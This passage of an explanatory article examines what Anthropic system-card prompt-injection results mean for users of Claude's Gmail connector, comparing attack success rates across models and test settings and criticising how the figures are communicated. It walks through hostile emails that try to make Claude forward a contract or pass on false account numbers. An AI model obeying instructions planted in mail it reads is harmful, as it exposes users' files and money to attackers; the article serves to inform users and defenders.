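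The same card also contains evidence against relying on this. In coding, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 were almost equally hard to attack without safeguards, with fewer than 0.5% of attempts succeeding against either. In the browser, attackers succeeded 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5. The attacks differed between the two tests, so the setting may not be the only cause. Still, nobody could have predicted the thirtyfold difference in the browser from the coding results alone, and neither test is a safe basis for predicting the result for a mailbox.

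Two people with the same Gmail connector could also have faced very different risks, depending on which model they chose. In the Opus 4.5 card, a single coding attack succeeded 0.3% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 17.7% of the time against Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released earlier the same autumn.

Even a perfect measurement of the model would leave out much of what determines the damage, including which tools Claude has. Suppose that the share of hostile emails that Claude obeys falls from 6% to 0.6% over a year, and that Claude gains the ability to forward mail in the same year. At the start, an email that tells Claude to forward a contract through the Gmail connector always fails because the connector has no forwarding tool. At the end, such an email gets as far as a request to forward the contract six times in a thousand, even though Claude obeys hostile emails only a tenth as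 often as before.

Whether the contract then leaves the mailbox depends on the approval settings, and the total damage depends on which other files and tools Claude can reach. The system cards don't describe those settings or that access for connectors.

The tests also leave out harms that can occur when Claude does its task as asked. In the MCP test, an attack succeeded only if Claude followed instructions that took it away from its task. If Claude accurately reports a false account number from a fraudulent email, the user might lose money, but this would not count as a successful attack.

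The cards look too pessimistic in some respects because they leave out that many users have approvals on and that most never receive a carefully prepared attack. They are good evidence that the model can fail and that newer models fail less often on the same test. They don't give a risk figure for the Gmail connector. To get one, Anthropic would need to test the connector with its real tools, permissions and defaults.

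### How an ordinary user would find the numbers

The Opus 4.6 card has 212 pages, according to VentureBeat, and the prompt-injection results begin on page 83. Anthropic's Boris Cherny was excited about the Opus 5 results but called them "a bit buried in the system card" in a post quoted by Willison (2026).

Anthropic had published a more accessible version at least once, in a July 2025 summary of its Claude 4 safety tests. There, Anthropic explained that malicious content on websites or in documents could be used to try to make Claude copy passwords or personal information, and gave the prevention scores for both models. The explanation was short and clear enough for a support article, and it mentioned documents, which Claude had been able to open through the Google connectors since April.

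Most people who hear about the results will probably get them from the press, which can easily leave out the test conditions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attacks succeeded across 129 scenarios and called Opus 5 nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. But that result depended on Auto mode, and the test covered only browser tasks in one product. A Gmail user could easily think the headline applies to their mailbox.

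Anthropic may have kept rates out of its connector articles to avoid such misunderstandings. A number in a support article can go out of date quickly. The rate for Opus 4.5, for example, changed from zero to 78.6%. The 0.08% in the Chrome article is also hard to interpret without knowing what it counts. But Anthropic could have avoided these problems by saying when and in what setting it measured a rate. In autumn 2025 it could have told Gmail users that about six in 100 attacks had succeeded in its latest test with simulated mail and documents, even with a safeguard, and that Claude couldn't send email through the connector, which limited what an attacker could do.
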